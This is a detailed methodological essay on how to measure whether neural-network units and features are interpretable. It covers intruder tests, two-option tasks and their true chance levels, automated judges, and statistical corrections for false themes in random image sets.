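Intruder tests have one right answer and judges must choose, so judges don't have to decide how much resemblance is enough. The test came from research on topic models, programs that sort the words of a collection of documents into themes. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) used large studies with people to check whether those themes made sense. According to Mayhew's (2013) lecture slides, they took the five most probable words in a topic and added one that was improbable there but probable in another topic. The last condition matters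 because a word that was rare everywhere might stand out just for being unusual.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) adapted the test to images. Its program cuts photographs into segments and groups similar segments into concepts. Thirty people tried to find the one image in six that differed conceptually from the rest, where guessing would succeed 17% of the time. In a second task, thirty people saw four segments from a concept beside four random segments from photographs of the same class. They chose the set that formed a concept and named the concept. Because they knew that one of the two sets was real, this task can't show how often they would have found a theme in the random set alone.

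Random sets can't raise the average score in an intruder test above chance. If all five images are unrelated and the researcher picks one at random to call the intruder, a judge will choose it 20% of the time on average, whatever themes they imagine in the others. But an individual unit can still score highly without a real theme. Suppose one picture in a random set is much brighter than the rest, and every judge picks it. One time in five, that picture will be the designated intruder, and all the judges will be right.

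Adding sets therefore removes lucky results more reliably than adding judges does. If a researcher makes five sets from different images for each unit and requires a judge to find the intruder in at least four, a unit with no theme passes 0.7% of the time.

O'Mahony and colleagues' method takes the images that activate a neuron most strongly, clusters them and turns each cluster into a direction. All eight participants, three of them experts, found the intruder in all four questions. Even if the participants would all have picked the same picture in a random set, they would get all four right by luck only once in 625 times, so the perfect score is unlikely to be a fluke. But four questions give little evidence of how many of the method's directions have a theme. If we treat the four as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of directions that would pass starts at 40%.

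### Where the intruder comes from

The intruder in O'Mahony and colleagues' test came from another cluster of the same neuron's images. For instance, one neuron responded to both apples and sports fields, and the method separated them into two directions. People can easily tell these images apart, even though the same neuron responds to both. The method had separated the clusters because the network represents them differently.

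The source of the intruder determines how specific a theme the judge has to notice. When four images show dog faces and the intruder is a wheel, the judge only has to notice that the others are animals. If the intruder is a cat's face, the judge has to notice that the others are dogs, and if it is a dog's paw, that they are faces. The same unit might score close to 100% with the wheel and much less with the paw.

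In the study for *CRAFT* (2022), a method that finds concepts within a class of images, 73 participants each looked for 30 intruders. Each intruder came from a different concept of the *same* class, so participants couldn't find it just by recognising a different kind of object. This makes the task a fairer test of a claim about specific parts or textures.

The effect of changing the source is clearest in work on text. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed judges four passages that activated an SAE feature and one intruder that did not. The intruder always activated another feature, and the researchers highlighted a similar number of words in it so that judges could not identify it by its formatting. People found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features, compared with 20% by chance. They found it 78% of the time when the four activating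 passages came from the feature's strongest activations.

They then gave a language model a harder version, in which all five passages activated the same feature but one, the intruder, did so at a different strength. Accuracy was highest, at 51%, for a weak intruder among the strongest passages, and fell to about 13% for a strong intruder among weak passages. Random guessing would score 20%, so the lower result suggests that the model tended to pick one of the other passages. Several judges with the same tendency could agree on a wrong answer.

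A correct answer does not show which theme the judge used. In an example from the 2025 study that allowed "no pattern", participants could identify the intruder as the only bird or as the only animal with a black coat. A researcher who wants to test for "not birds" should choose intruders that match the other images in colour, or ask judges to explain their choice. An intruder test also does not show whether the theme has a name, which suits researchers who think a unit can be understandable without one.

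### Crowd workers, experts and authors

Crowd workers usually have no stake in the result, and researchers can afford to hire many of them. Their main weaknesses are carelessness and a wish to give the expected answer. The 2025 study of text concepts required workers to pass a screening test and had three people answer each question. Including a few obviously random sets, such as one with a wheel, a fish and a page of text, could also show whether workers will answer "no theme".

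Experts may recognise patterns that others miss, especially in early layers, where units respond to textures and edges. In Zhou and colleagues' data, workers approved 68% of the human texture labels in the first layer and 96% in the last, which suggests that simple textures are harder to describe. But experts also know more possible themes, so more coincidences may look meaningful to them. None of the studies described here compared how often experts and crowd workers report themes in random sets. A study that uses experts should therefore measure how often those experts do so.

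Authors have the strongest reason to see a theme, so blinding matters most for them. The question they answer also matters. Kissane and colleagues judged for themselves whether a feature was interpretable. Paulo and Belrose also did the human judging themselves, but they used an intruder test, where hoping for a good result doesn't reveal the right answer. They shuffled the order of the features so that they wouldn't learn a feature's theme from seeing it repeatedly.

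### Automated judges

An automated judge can score far more units than people can. The simplest kind compares images without naming what they show. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces the Machine Interpretability Score, which replaces people in a two-option task. The judge sees images that strongly activate a unit and images that barely do, then decides which of two new images activates it more.

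Let *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ be the two sets of example images, and *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ the new images that do and do not activate the unit. For any new image *q*, let *s*(*q*, *E*) be its average similarity to the images in *E*, as measured by DreamSim, a program tuned to match people's judgements of visual similarity. The score first asks how much closer each new image is to the activating examples than to the others:

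Δ₊ = *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻) and Δ₋ = *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻).

It then converts the difference into an estimated probability of choosing correctly,

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(Δ₊ − Δ₋))),

and averages *p* over 20 tasks for the unit. The researchers chose the constant *α* using 5% of the units that people had already scored, and report a value of 0.16. That can't be right if *α* multiplies the difference as their formula has it. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so *p* could never exceed 0.65, yet some units scored 0.99. They presumably divide by 0.16 instead. A difference of 0.25 would then give a probability of 0.83.

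The score correlated strongly with people's accuracy, at 0.98 for averages over whole models and 0.80 for individual units, where noise in the human data would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. The researchers also used the score to pick untested units, 42 with the highest scores and 42 with the lowest in each of two networks. The 236 crowd workers who then did the task were most accurate on the high-scoring units and least accurate on the low-scoring ones. The automated version covered more than 70 million units in 835 models, while an earlier human study had cost at least $12,000 to cover some of the units in nine models.

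The score follows a fixed rule, so expecting a theme can't raise it. Subjects that are common throughout the collection also tend to cancel out, since dogs are as likely to appear in *E*⁻ as in *E*⁺ unless the unit responds to them. If all the images were random, the average score would be about 0.5. But even the 42 lowest-scoring units averaged 0.63 in one network and 0.59 in the other, so 0.5 may be too low a baseline for a claim about particular units. Computing the score for random directions in the same layer would give a better baseline.

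Researchers use language models differently, to write labels and test them, as in the comparison of trained and random Pythia models. Paulo and Belrose describe three ways to test a label, each using a model that isn't given the activations. In simulation, the model predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token. In detection, it predicts whether a passage activates the feature at all. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the feature responds to a highlighted token. Researchers may also ask a model to rate how well the label fits, which is phrase-checking with an automated judge.

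Detection on new passages catches most coincidences, but it is worse at catching labels that are too broad. Suppose a feature responds to weights, such as "10 kg", but its label is just "numbers". The test contains 50 passages with weights and 50 without, and ten of those without weights contain some other number. A model using the label correctly would accept all 50 passages with weights and wrongly accept those ten, for an accuracy of 90%. If all 50 of the other passages contained numbers, its accuracy would fall to 50%. As with intruders, the test's difficulty depends on what the researcher chooses for comparison.

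### Do vision-language models see themes in random images?

Researchers increasingly use vision-language models to describe what image units respond to. These models' false-positive rate on random sets of images appears to be unknown, but results from other tasks suggest that it will vary widely from one model to another.

*Visual Sanad* (2026) gave such models images of Qur'anic verses with wrong citations and measured how often they accepted the citations. GPT-5.5 accepted none, while Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, accepted 79% to 87%, depending on the type of error. GPT-4o accepted 3% of wrong citations from a distant part of the same chapter, but 24% of those from other chapters with similar wording. These figures can't serve as a baseline, because checking a citation is not the same as looking for a theme, but they show why a rate measured for one model should not be assumed for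 another.

*When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) measured false positives in single images by asking models yes-or-no questions about absent attributes. It also compared the models' answers with their tendency to say "yes" when given no real image. The information the models took from the image explained individual errors better than this tendency did.

The same approach would work for sets. A researcher could show a model several hundred random sets mixed with an equal number from real units, all in the same layout and with a prompt that allows "no theme". With 400 random sets, a measured false-positive rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about ±4.5 points. Asking the same model repeatedly about 20 sets would be much less informative, because it may make the same mistake on a given set every time.

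It would also help to change one part of the prompt at a time. If the rate of false themes rises when the prompt calls the images "related", the wording causes some of them. Shuffling the images would show whether their order matters, and a grid of blank squares would show whether the model names a theme when there is nothing to see. The researcher should also measure the hit rate. People should judge some of the same sets, because two language models that agree may have learned the same habits from similar data.

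### A recommended procedure

For a study of whether people can understand individual units, the following order avoids most of these problems:

1. Choose random sets that match the claim, as many of them as real sets, and give both the same number of images, crop size and layout.
2. Hide the source of every set from the judges, and mix the sets in random order. Tell judges that about half of them are random and that "no theme" is often the right answer. At the pace of the NeuroCartography workers, 40 sets would take someone about 25 minutes.
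3. Ask whether at least a fixed number of the images, such as five out of six, share something specific. Judges who say "yes" should name it in a few words and then rate their confidence. They should not see anyone else's name first.
4. Only then show suggested phrases, if the study needs them. Half should belong to the set and half to other units, and judges should not be able to go back and change the names they gave.
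5. Give each name to a second judge who hasn't seen the original images. This judge uses the name to sort new images into those that activate the unit and those that do not. Some of the non-activating images should be near misses, such as cats for a unit named "dogs".
6. Put the names from random sets through the same test. A set of random images has no unit behind it, so the new images should be two more random draws from the same collection, with one draw labelled as the target. Names should pick out the target about half the time. If they do clearly better, something other than the theme is giving the answer away.
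7. Publish the results for every judge and every set, including how often judges named a theme in the random sets and which names they gave.

A study that can't afford all seven steps should keep the random sets and the test on new images, and save money by showing each set to fewer judges. Showing 100 random sets to three judges each will usually give a better estimate of the false-positive rate than showing ten sets to 30 judges each.

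## Forced-choice tests and their true chance level

In two experiments with two-option tasks, people scored as much as 60%, above the 50% expected from guessing, with little or no information about what the unit responds to. In one of them, the score differed between networks. Two-option tasks may therefore still need random sets as a baseline.

### One trial of the two-option task

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed the task that several later studies adapted. For each unit, a channel of InceptionV1, they ranked the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set by the channel's average activation.

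Suppose a channel responds to dog faces. The reference images are nine strongly activating photographs on the right of the participant's screen, perhaps all of dogs, and nine weakly activating ones on the left, perhaps of buildings and landscapes. In the middle are two new photographs, the query images, say a terrier and a bridge. One comes from ranks 91 to 110 by activation and the other from the 20 lowest-ranked photographs. The participant picks the one they think activates the channel strongly by clicking 1, 2 or 3 beside it, depending on how confident they are. The screen then shows which answer was right. For participants who knew nothing about neural networks, the researchers described the strongly activating photographs as the "favorite images" of a computer program.

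In other trials, feature visualisations replaced the reference photographs, but the query images were always photographs. Ten people who knew about image networks did the task for 45 channels. They were right in 92% ± 2 of trials with reference photographs and 82% ± 4 with feature visualisations.

Like an intruder test, this design seems to solve the problem of false themes, because an imagined theme will lead the judge to the wrong query image as often as the right one. If the references carry no information, accuracy should be 50%, however many patterns people see.

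That holds only if nothing else on the screen helps the judge find the answer. The two query images come from opposite ends of a ranking, so they may differ in ways that have little to do with the channel's theme. If photographs at the bottom tend to be plain and those near the top tend to be detailed, a judge who always picks the busier picture will beat 50% without looking at the references.

Borowski and colleagues checked for such clues by showing the same ten people query images with no references. They plot the accuracy and describe it as close to chance, but don't give the number in the text. Even if the 450 answers were independent, the margin of error would be more than four percentage points, so a small advantage over chance could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also looked through individual trials and were often surprised that participants had found the right image. They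 could not say how the participants had done it.

### Above 50% with no reference images

Results on a related task a year later differed much more clearly from 50%. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether reference images help people predict the effect of hiding part of a picture. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different place. In one copy the square reduced the activation most, and in the other it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

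Each of five groups of 50 crowd workers saw a different kind of reference image, or none:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% ± 3 |
| Feature visualisations | 68% ± 4 |
| Photographs, alone or mixed with visualisations, or with all but one patch blurred | 66% to 67% |

Participants who saw feature visualisations chose correctly 68% of the time according to the paper's summary, and 67% according to its results section. The visualisations seem to add 17 or 18 points when compared with 50%, but only seven or eight when compared with the group that saw no references. Training could explain part of that smaller gap, because everyone who saw references had to repeat the practice trials until they got them all right, while the group without references did not.

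People can reach 60% without references because some parts of a photograph matter to most units. A square over the main object is more likely to hide what the unit responds to than a square over empty sky. Zimmermann and colleagues tested simple rules that use no information about the unit. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object most visible gave 63%, as did choosing the copy whose square covers the area with less variation in colour and brightness. The workers' choices agreed most with a third rule, which was to choose the copy whose square covers the part that people are less likely to look at.

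The score without explanations can be higher still if participants learn during the task. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, asked people to predict which of two classes a network would choose for an image, such as husky or wolf. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some also saw heatmaps of the areas that supposedly mattered to the network, but only while studying.

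Participants who studied without heatmaps were right 63% of the time in the last husky and wolf test, and 79% when the classes were two families of leaves. They had seen the network's answers, so they could work out part of its rule. The best heatmap method in the last leaf test reached 86%, which is 36 points above guessing but only eight above the score without heatmaps.

Heatmaps could help simply by making people pay more attention, so Colin and colleagues added a control that most studies lack. One group saw maps, made without using the network, that highlighted eye-catching parts of each image. In the last test, this group scored 61% for huskies and wolves and 80% for leaves. The researchers conclude that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the network. That fits the husky and wolf results, but for leaves the control group did slightly better than the group without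 heatmaps in all three tests. If a study compares explanations only with no explanation, researchers can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the content of the explanations or from having something extra to look at.

Predicting a class is a different task from judging a unit, so none of these scores can serve as the baseline for Borowski's task. But they show that researchers have to check each time whether the chance level is 50%.

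### Ruling out the wrong image

Borowski's task has another shortcut that a test without references cannot detect. The wrong query image comes from the same end of the ranking as the nine weakly activating references, so it may look like them. Suppose the weakly activating photographs mostly show monkeys, the strongly activating ones have nothing obvious in common, and one of the query images is a monkey. The judge can correctly reject the monkey without knowing what the unit detects.

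Weakly activating images often have something in common. The lowest-ranked images for a unit are the highest-ranked for the opposite direction, and the experiments with random directions suggest that the top images for almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Borowski and colleagues also measured activations before the network sets negative values to zero, so their lowest-ranked images pushed the channel well below zero rather than just leaving it inactive.

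In interviews after the experiment, a few participants told Borowski and colleagues that they had noticed this shortcut. They said that comparing the two panels was a crucial clue, and that the choice was trivial once they had recognised the weakly activating query image. The researchers then ran a second experiment, with 23 participants, in which some trials left out the weakly activating references. Accuracy tended to be lower in those trials, as we would expect if participants had been using these references to rule out a query image. But the references can also help participants understand what a unit responds to, for example by showing that dogs activate it and cats do not.

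Whether ruling out is a flaw depends on what the score is meant to measure. Borowski and colleagues wanted to know how well extreme images help people predict a unit's response, and they deliberately made the task as easy as they could. Someone who knows that monkeys lower a unit's activation can correctly predict part of its response. Ruling out becomes a problem when a researcher treats the same score as evidence that the *strongly* activating images have a clear theme.

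Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024, revised March 2026) tried to block the shortcut in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They compared neurons in ResNet-50 with directions from a learned dictionary, a short list of directions fitted to the layer's activations. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most strongly and used CRAFT to find ten directions that together reproduce the layer's activations for those images. They kept the direction that was strongest for the most images.

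Their first experiment used Borowski's design. In the second, they looked up the ImageNet labels of the strongly activating references and searched the 400 images with the weakest activations for nine with the same labels. If the strong panel showed dogs, the weak panel should show dogs too. When they could not find enough matches, they moved to a broader category, up to four times. They had to drop one of the 80 units.

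| Experiment on ResNet-50 | Neurons | Learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 78.8% ± 1.5 | 83.5% ± 1.4 |
| Weak references matched by label | 76.2% ± 1.6 | 85.1% ± 1.4 |

If people had often been ruling out the wrong image by its category, both scores should have fallen. The score for neurons fell by 2.6 points, slightly more than the margins of error can explain. The score for the dictionary rose by 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. This widened the dictionary's advantage from 4.7 to 8.9 points. Neurons, which more often respond to several unrelated things, may have been getting more help from the weak panel. But the matched images came from the lowest 400 and the original ones from the lowest 20, so the two experiments differ in more than labels.

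After looking through the trials, Colin and colleagues judged the control only partly successful. The method has gaps. If the search has to go as far as "animal", a panel of dogs can be paired with a panel of fish, and the judge can still sort by category. Images with the same label can also share a background or colour that reveals the answer. Anyone who copies this control should match the wrong query image as well. If both panels show dogs and only one of the query images does, the judge can pick the dog without knowing anything about the unit.

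The controlled task also changed a comparison between networks. ResNet-50 and the older VGG16 scored similarly for neurons, at 76.2% and 77.1%, but with learned dictionaries ResNet-50 led by 85.1% to 81.5%. Neither comparison shows what people would have scored with no useful information about the strong images, because matching the labels changes the weak panel but doesn't measure how much help people still get.

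### Replacing the strongly activating images

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured that score directly in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. In trials for two networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, they replaced the nine strongly activating reference images with images ranked around 25,000 out of 50,000, which give little or no information about what excites a unit. Participants still looked for the image that matched these references. If the task measured only whether people understood the unit's theme, accuracy should have fallen to 50%.

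| Network | Participants | Trials | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1% to 62.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3% to 55.9% |

The size of the effect is easier to see with a simple model. If a judge can identify the wrong image in a share *r* of trials and guesses in the rest, accuracy is

*r* + (1 − *r*)/2.

The judges' accuracy of 60.0% for ResNet-50 then means that they found the answer in 20% of trials despite the missing information. Their accuracy of 53.6% for ViT-B/32 means that they did so in 7%. The difference could arise if ResNet-50's weakly activating images are more alike, but nobody has tested that.

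Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) reported the original scores for these networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They used Borowski's task to compare nine networks and collected about 76,000 usable answers for 767 units. They found no sign that larger networks or larger training sets made units easier to understand, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. They assumed that a network nobody could understand at all would score 50%.

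ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%, so ResNet-50 looked slightly more interpretable. Colin and colleagues subtracted their new baselines from these scores, which leaves 83 − 60.0 = 23.0 points for ResNet-50 and 80 − 53.6 = 26.4 points for ViT-B/32 (they print 27). They claim that this reverses the ranking, but the subtraction alone doesn't show whether the reversal holds after accounting for sampling error or under other ways of correcting the scores.

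The comparison also mixes two studies. Colin and colleagues say that they ran the original version of the trial alongside the altered one, but they subtract from the 2023 scores, which came from different participants. The same group had already repeated the original task with nearly the same ResNet-50 neurons in *Choosing the right basis* and obtained 78.8% rather than 83%. This four-point difference between studies is larger than the gap between the two networks, so a researcher should measure the score and its baseline in the same study.

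The experiment does not show how much the shortcut contributes to an ordinary trial. When the right panel contains nothing useful, people have good reason to study the weak images on the left, but they may hardly look at them when the strong images have an obvious theme. The baseline shows what people can achieve when the remaining clues are all they have. It does not separate clues in the weak panel from clues in the query images. Borowski's result without references suggests that the query images provide few clues, but it came from a different network and ten participants.

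### Measuring the chance level in a new study

A few control conditions can separate these influences. They should all use the same units and query images as the main experiment:

| Images on the strong side | Images on the weak side | What can still raise accuracy above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Differences between the query images |
| Mid-ranked | Mid-ranked | The same differences, plus any extra effort that reference images encourage |
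| Mid-ranked | Weakly activating | Everything above, plus ruling out the wrong image |
| Strongly activating | Mid-ranked | Differences between the query images and the theme of the strong images, with little help from ruling out |

If a study can include only one control, the third row is the best choice for Borowski's design because it keeps everything except the strong images. Each condition should have different participants, since someone who has already seen a unit's strong images might remember them. As with random sets, each network in a comparison needs its own control.

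The control also has to match the difficulty of the main task. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their 2023 experiment for two networks with less extreme query images. Accuracy dropped sharply when these images came from the 99th percentile of activation rather than the very top, and with synthetic references it fell almost to 50%. A less extreme wrong image should also be harder to rule out, so a baseline measured on the easier task may be too high for the harder one.

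The shortcut can also raise the Machine Interpretability Score, which automates the task, because the score depends partly on how closely the wrong image resembles the weakly activating examples.

### Tasks with no wrong image to rule out

Colin and colleagues later replaced the two-option task. They studied SAE features in six vision transformers, image networks that process a picture as a grid of patches. Two had learned from labelled photographs. The other four were general-purpose models. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images without labels, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with captions. The analysis used 13,400 answers from 377 people.

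Participants saw a feature visualisation and nine strongly activating photographs, each with a heatmap showing where the feature was active. There were no weakly activating images and no pair to choose from. In one task, participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they thought the feature would be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

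To score a click, the researchers made a heatmap of the new photograph with a method called RISE, which covers random parts of an image and records how the feature's activation changes. They then found the share *p* of the heatmap's pixels with a value no higher than the one at the click. If *p*_μ is the corresponding share for the heatmap's average value, the score is

*s* = 0.5 × *p*/*p*_μ when *p* is below *p*_μ, and

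*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *p*_μ)/(1 − *p*_μ) otherwise.

A click on the hottest point scores 1, and a click on a point of average heat scores 0.5. Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but random clicks will not usually average 0.5. A random click is equally likely to land at any heat percentile *p* between 0 and 1, so the average score is 0.75 − 0.5*p*_μ, where *p*_μ is the fraction of pixels below the average heat. This equals 0.5 only when half of the pixels are below average. If a feature is active in one small spot, 80% of the pixels may be below average, and random clicks would average 0.35.

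People don't click at random either, because many ImageNet photographs have one main object near the middle, and someone with no idea what the feature means would probably click on it. This could produce higher scores for networks whose features tend to respond to main objects than for networks whose features respond to backgrounds. The click task could therefore have a different baseline for each network, which is the fault it was meant to correct. Researchers could check by showing some participants the explanation of a different feature, then scoring their clicks as usual. Colin and colleagues don't describe such a condition.

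The researchers scored the descriptions in two ways. *Plausibility* is the average CLIP similarity between a description and small crops from the nine photographs. Its chance level is 0.19, the average when descriptions are paired with crops from other features. This is a fairer baseline than the one for clicks because it uses real descriptions. *Agreement* is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, as measured by a language model. The researchers give no baseline for it.

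| Network | Click score (RISE) | Same clicks scored with HSIC | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 0.803 | 0.692 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 0.860 | 0.738 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.649 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.724 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.722 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
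| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.578 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four general-purpose models did worse on clicks, plausibility and agreement than ViT-B, the network of similar size trained on labels. The two tasks require quite different answers, so their matching results are useful evidence.

However, the click scores depend heavily on the heatmaps. The researchers treated each heatmap as the correct answer, but it is only an estimate of where a feature is active. When they scored the same clicks with HSIC, another method of making heatmaps, every network's score fell. ViT-B stayed on top, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 0.064 to 0.014, and ViT-S dropped from second place to fourth. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, which is not statistically significant for six networks. Participants had also studied RISE heatmaps before they clicked, so they may partly have learned where hot spots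 tend to appear in RISE heatmaps.

Plausibility has a similar weakness because it uses CLIP to judge whether a description fits. The researchers repeated the scoring with six other models that link images and text. SigLIP came last every time, and ViT-B stayed ahead of the four general-purpose models. They acknowledge that no such model can confirm what a feature represents. They also tested only six networks, nearly all the same size. They did not test ResNet-50 or ViT-B/32, so the new tasks cannot show which of those two is easier to understand.

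People's confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). They were most confident about DINOv2, with an average of 3.68, yet it had the lowest scores for clicks and agreement and the second-lowest for plausibility. Its lead in confidence was small, since the averages for all six networks lie within 0.3 points of each other, but ranking the networks by confidence would still have put one of the least interpretable first.

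Confidence is not always so misleading. In Borowski's experiment, people were both more accurate and more confident with photographs than with synthetic images.

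## Correcting scores and comparing methods

The obvious way to use a baseline is to subtract it from the score. When Colin and colleagues did this for two networks, ViT-B/32 overtook ResNet-50. Another standard correction, applied to the same scores and baselines, ranks ResNet-50 higher again, so researchers need to know what each calculation assumes. Yes-or-no questions need a different calculation from two-option tasks.

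### From "yes" answers to a share of units

Suppose judges say for each unit whether its images have a theme. Let *H* be the hit rate and *F* the false-positive rate, counted here as the share of random sets in which judges report a theme. If a share *t* of the units really have a theme, judges will report one in a share

*o* = *tH* + (1 − *t*)*F*

of all the units. Researchers observe *o* and want *t*, so they rearrange:

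*t* = (*o* − *F*) / (*H* − *F*).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The table compares two imaginary methods for finding units, with a hit rate of 90% for both. The last column shows what happens if method B has a higher false-positive rate on random sets matched to its own units:

| | Method A | Method B | Method B, own random sets |
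|---|---|---|---|
| Units in which judges report a theme | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Random sets in which judges report a theme | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Corrected share of units with a theme | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Chance that an approved unit has a theme | 75% | 50% | 20% |

The bottom row is *tH*/*o*, the share of reported themes that are real. It matters to anyone who wants to use the approved units and not just count them. Half of the units approved under method B would have no real theme, or four in five if method B's own random sets are the right comparison.

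Simple subtraction would give 30% for method A and 15% for method B. Both are too low. Judges also say "yes" to some units without a theme, so each extra point in the true share raises the share of "yes" answers by only *H* − *F*, or 0.6 points.

When two methods have the same hit rate and false-positive rate, the correction widens the gap between their scores but can't change their order. The order can change when the rates differ, for example because one method picks all its units from a single layer and needs a baseline from that layer.

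The formula also assumes that judges report a theme as often for units without one as for random sets of images. Polysemantic units can break this assumption. If a unit responds to cats and cars, its top images may include five cats, and judges will report a theme more often than they do for random images. The corrected share will then include some units that respond to several unrelated things.

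A corrected share can also be negative. We should sometimes expect a slightly negative result from a method that finds nothing, and researchers should report it as it is. A strongly negative result suggests that people saw themes more easily in the random sets than in the method's own themeless units.

### Where the hit rate comes from

To measure a hit rate, researchers need sets that definitely have a theme. They can pick these by hand, as NeuroCartography did for some of its clusters, but people tend to pick clear examples. Judges will then notice more of the themes in the hand-picked sets than in ordinary units, which makes the measured hit rate too high and the corrected share too low. If judges notice only 75% of the themes in ordinary units, the true share in the example is 67% for method A, not 50%, and 33% for method B, not 25%.

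Two versions of one crowd-worker study show how much an error rate can change with the sample. The workers marked whether a named concept, such as a lizard, appeared in each photograph. The earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), tested five neurons with clear concepts and estimated that workers were wrong 13% of the time. The final version, *Beyond Top Activations*, used ten neurons with 600 images each and estimated a rate of about 23%. The samples may have differed in other ways too, but a correction using 13% would have been badly wrong if the true rate was closer to 23%.

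A better approach is to build sets whose themes vary in clarity. A researcher could take photographs that people have already labelled and make sets of nine in which all nine, seven or five contain the same concept. The hit rates for these sets would give a plausible range, and the researcher could report the corrected share at both ends of it.

Researchers can also calculate a minimum for the true share without measuring the hit rate. Because the hit rate cannot exceed 100%, the true share must be at least (*o* − *F*)/(1 − *F*). With the shared baseline, this minimum is 43% for method A and 21% for method B. It still depends on having the right false-positive rate and is subject to sampling error.

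### How many random sets are enough?

The correction magnifies sampling error. Suppose a study has 100 units, 100 random sets and 50 hand-picked sets, with one judgement for each. Method A's observed 60% has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points. The variance of the corrected share is approximately

Var(*t*) ≈ [Var(*o*) + (1 − *t*)² Var(*F*) + *t*² Var(*H*)] / (*H* − *F*)²,

which gives a margin of ±19 points around the corrected 50%. With only 14 random sets, it grows to ±27.

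Researchers often try to make up for a small number of random sets by showing each one to many judges. This helps less than the number of judgements suggests, because some random sets are more suggestive than others. With *m* sets, *k* judges per set and a correlation *ρ* between two judges' answers to the same set, the judgements are worth about

*mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones.

The NeuroCartography trial had about 14 random sets with 34 judgements each, or 477 in total. If judgements of the same set have a correlation of 0.1, the 477 give as much information as about 111 independent judgements. If the 30.6% is a share of sets, its margin is then about ±9 points, not the ±4 that 477 independent judgements would give. The value of 0.1 is an assumption, because nobody can calculate the correlation from the published results. It is not extreme, since the two judges' answers to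 the random sets of sentences in the BERT experiment imply a correlation of about 0.14.

The same number of judgements goes much further when researchers spread them over more sets:

| Random sets | Judges per set | Independent judgements they are worth | Margin around 30.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 34 | 111 | ±8.6 points |
| 48 | 10 | 253 | ±5.7 points |
| 96 | 5 | 343 | ±4.9 points |
| 160 | 3 | 400 | ±4.5 points |
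| 14 | Unlimited | 140 | ±7.6 points |

As the last row shows, no number of extra judges can make up for having only 14 sets.

If two methods share a set of baseline trials, an error in the false-positive rate moves both corrected shares in the same direction and mostly cancels out when they are compared. In the example with 14 random sets and 100 units per method, method A's 25-point lead has a margin of about ±25 points. If each method needs its own 14 random sets, the errors no longer cancel, and the margin rises to about ±43 points. Matched random sets are often the right comparison, but a study that uses them needs enough sets for each method.

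Researchers must choose between testing more units and judging each one more often. Colin and colleagues compared these options in a pilot with 80 neurons from DINOv2, drawing smaller samples from the full results and measuring how much the network's average score varied. The standard deviation was 0.014 with 30 neurons, and 0.028 with all 80 neurons but only one image and three trials for each. They therefore chose to test more features.

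The pilot overstates the benefit of testing more units. With 60 neurons the standard deviation fell to 0.006, but those 60 came from the same 80 that defined the correct answer. The figures suggest that the researchers sampled without replacement, in which case a sample of all 80 would have shown no error. For 60 neurons drawn from a network with thousands, the same variation between neurons would give a standard deviation of about 0.013. The advice to test more units still seems right, since extra trials on the same neurons can't show how other neurons would score.

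The simplest way to get an interval is to resample the data. The researcher draws units at random with replacement, keeping all the judgements for each unit together, and does the same with the random and hand-picked sets. They then recalculate the corrected share, repeat the process a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results. If each judge saw many sets, the researcher should resample judges too. With only about a dozen random sets, the interval will probably still be too narrow.

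### Why a majority vote may not help

A majority vote reduces mistakes that judges make independently. If each judge reports a theme in 30% of random sets, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of a five-judge panel will report one in only 16% of sets. With 25 judges, the figure falls below 2%.

But suppose a fifth of the random sets contain a chance resemblance that 90% of people notice, and that 15% of people see a theme in each of the other sets. The average judge still reports a theme in 30% of random sets. A majority of five judges reports one in 22%, and a majority of 25 in 20%. Adding judges removes the themes that only a few people imagine, but not those that nearly everyone sees.

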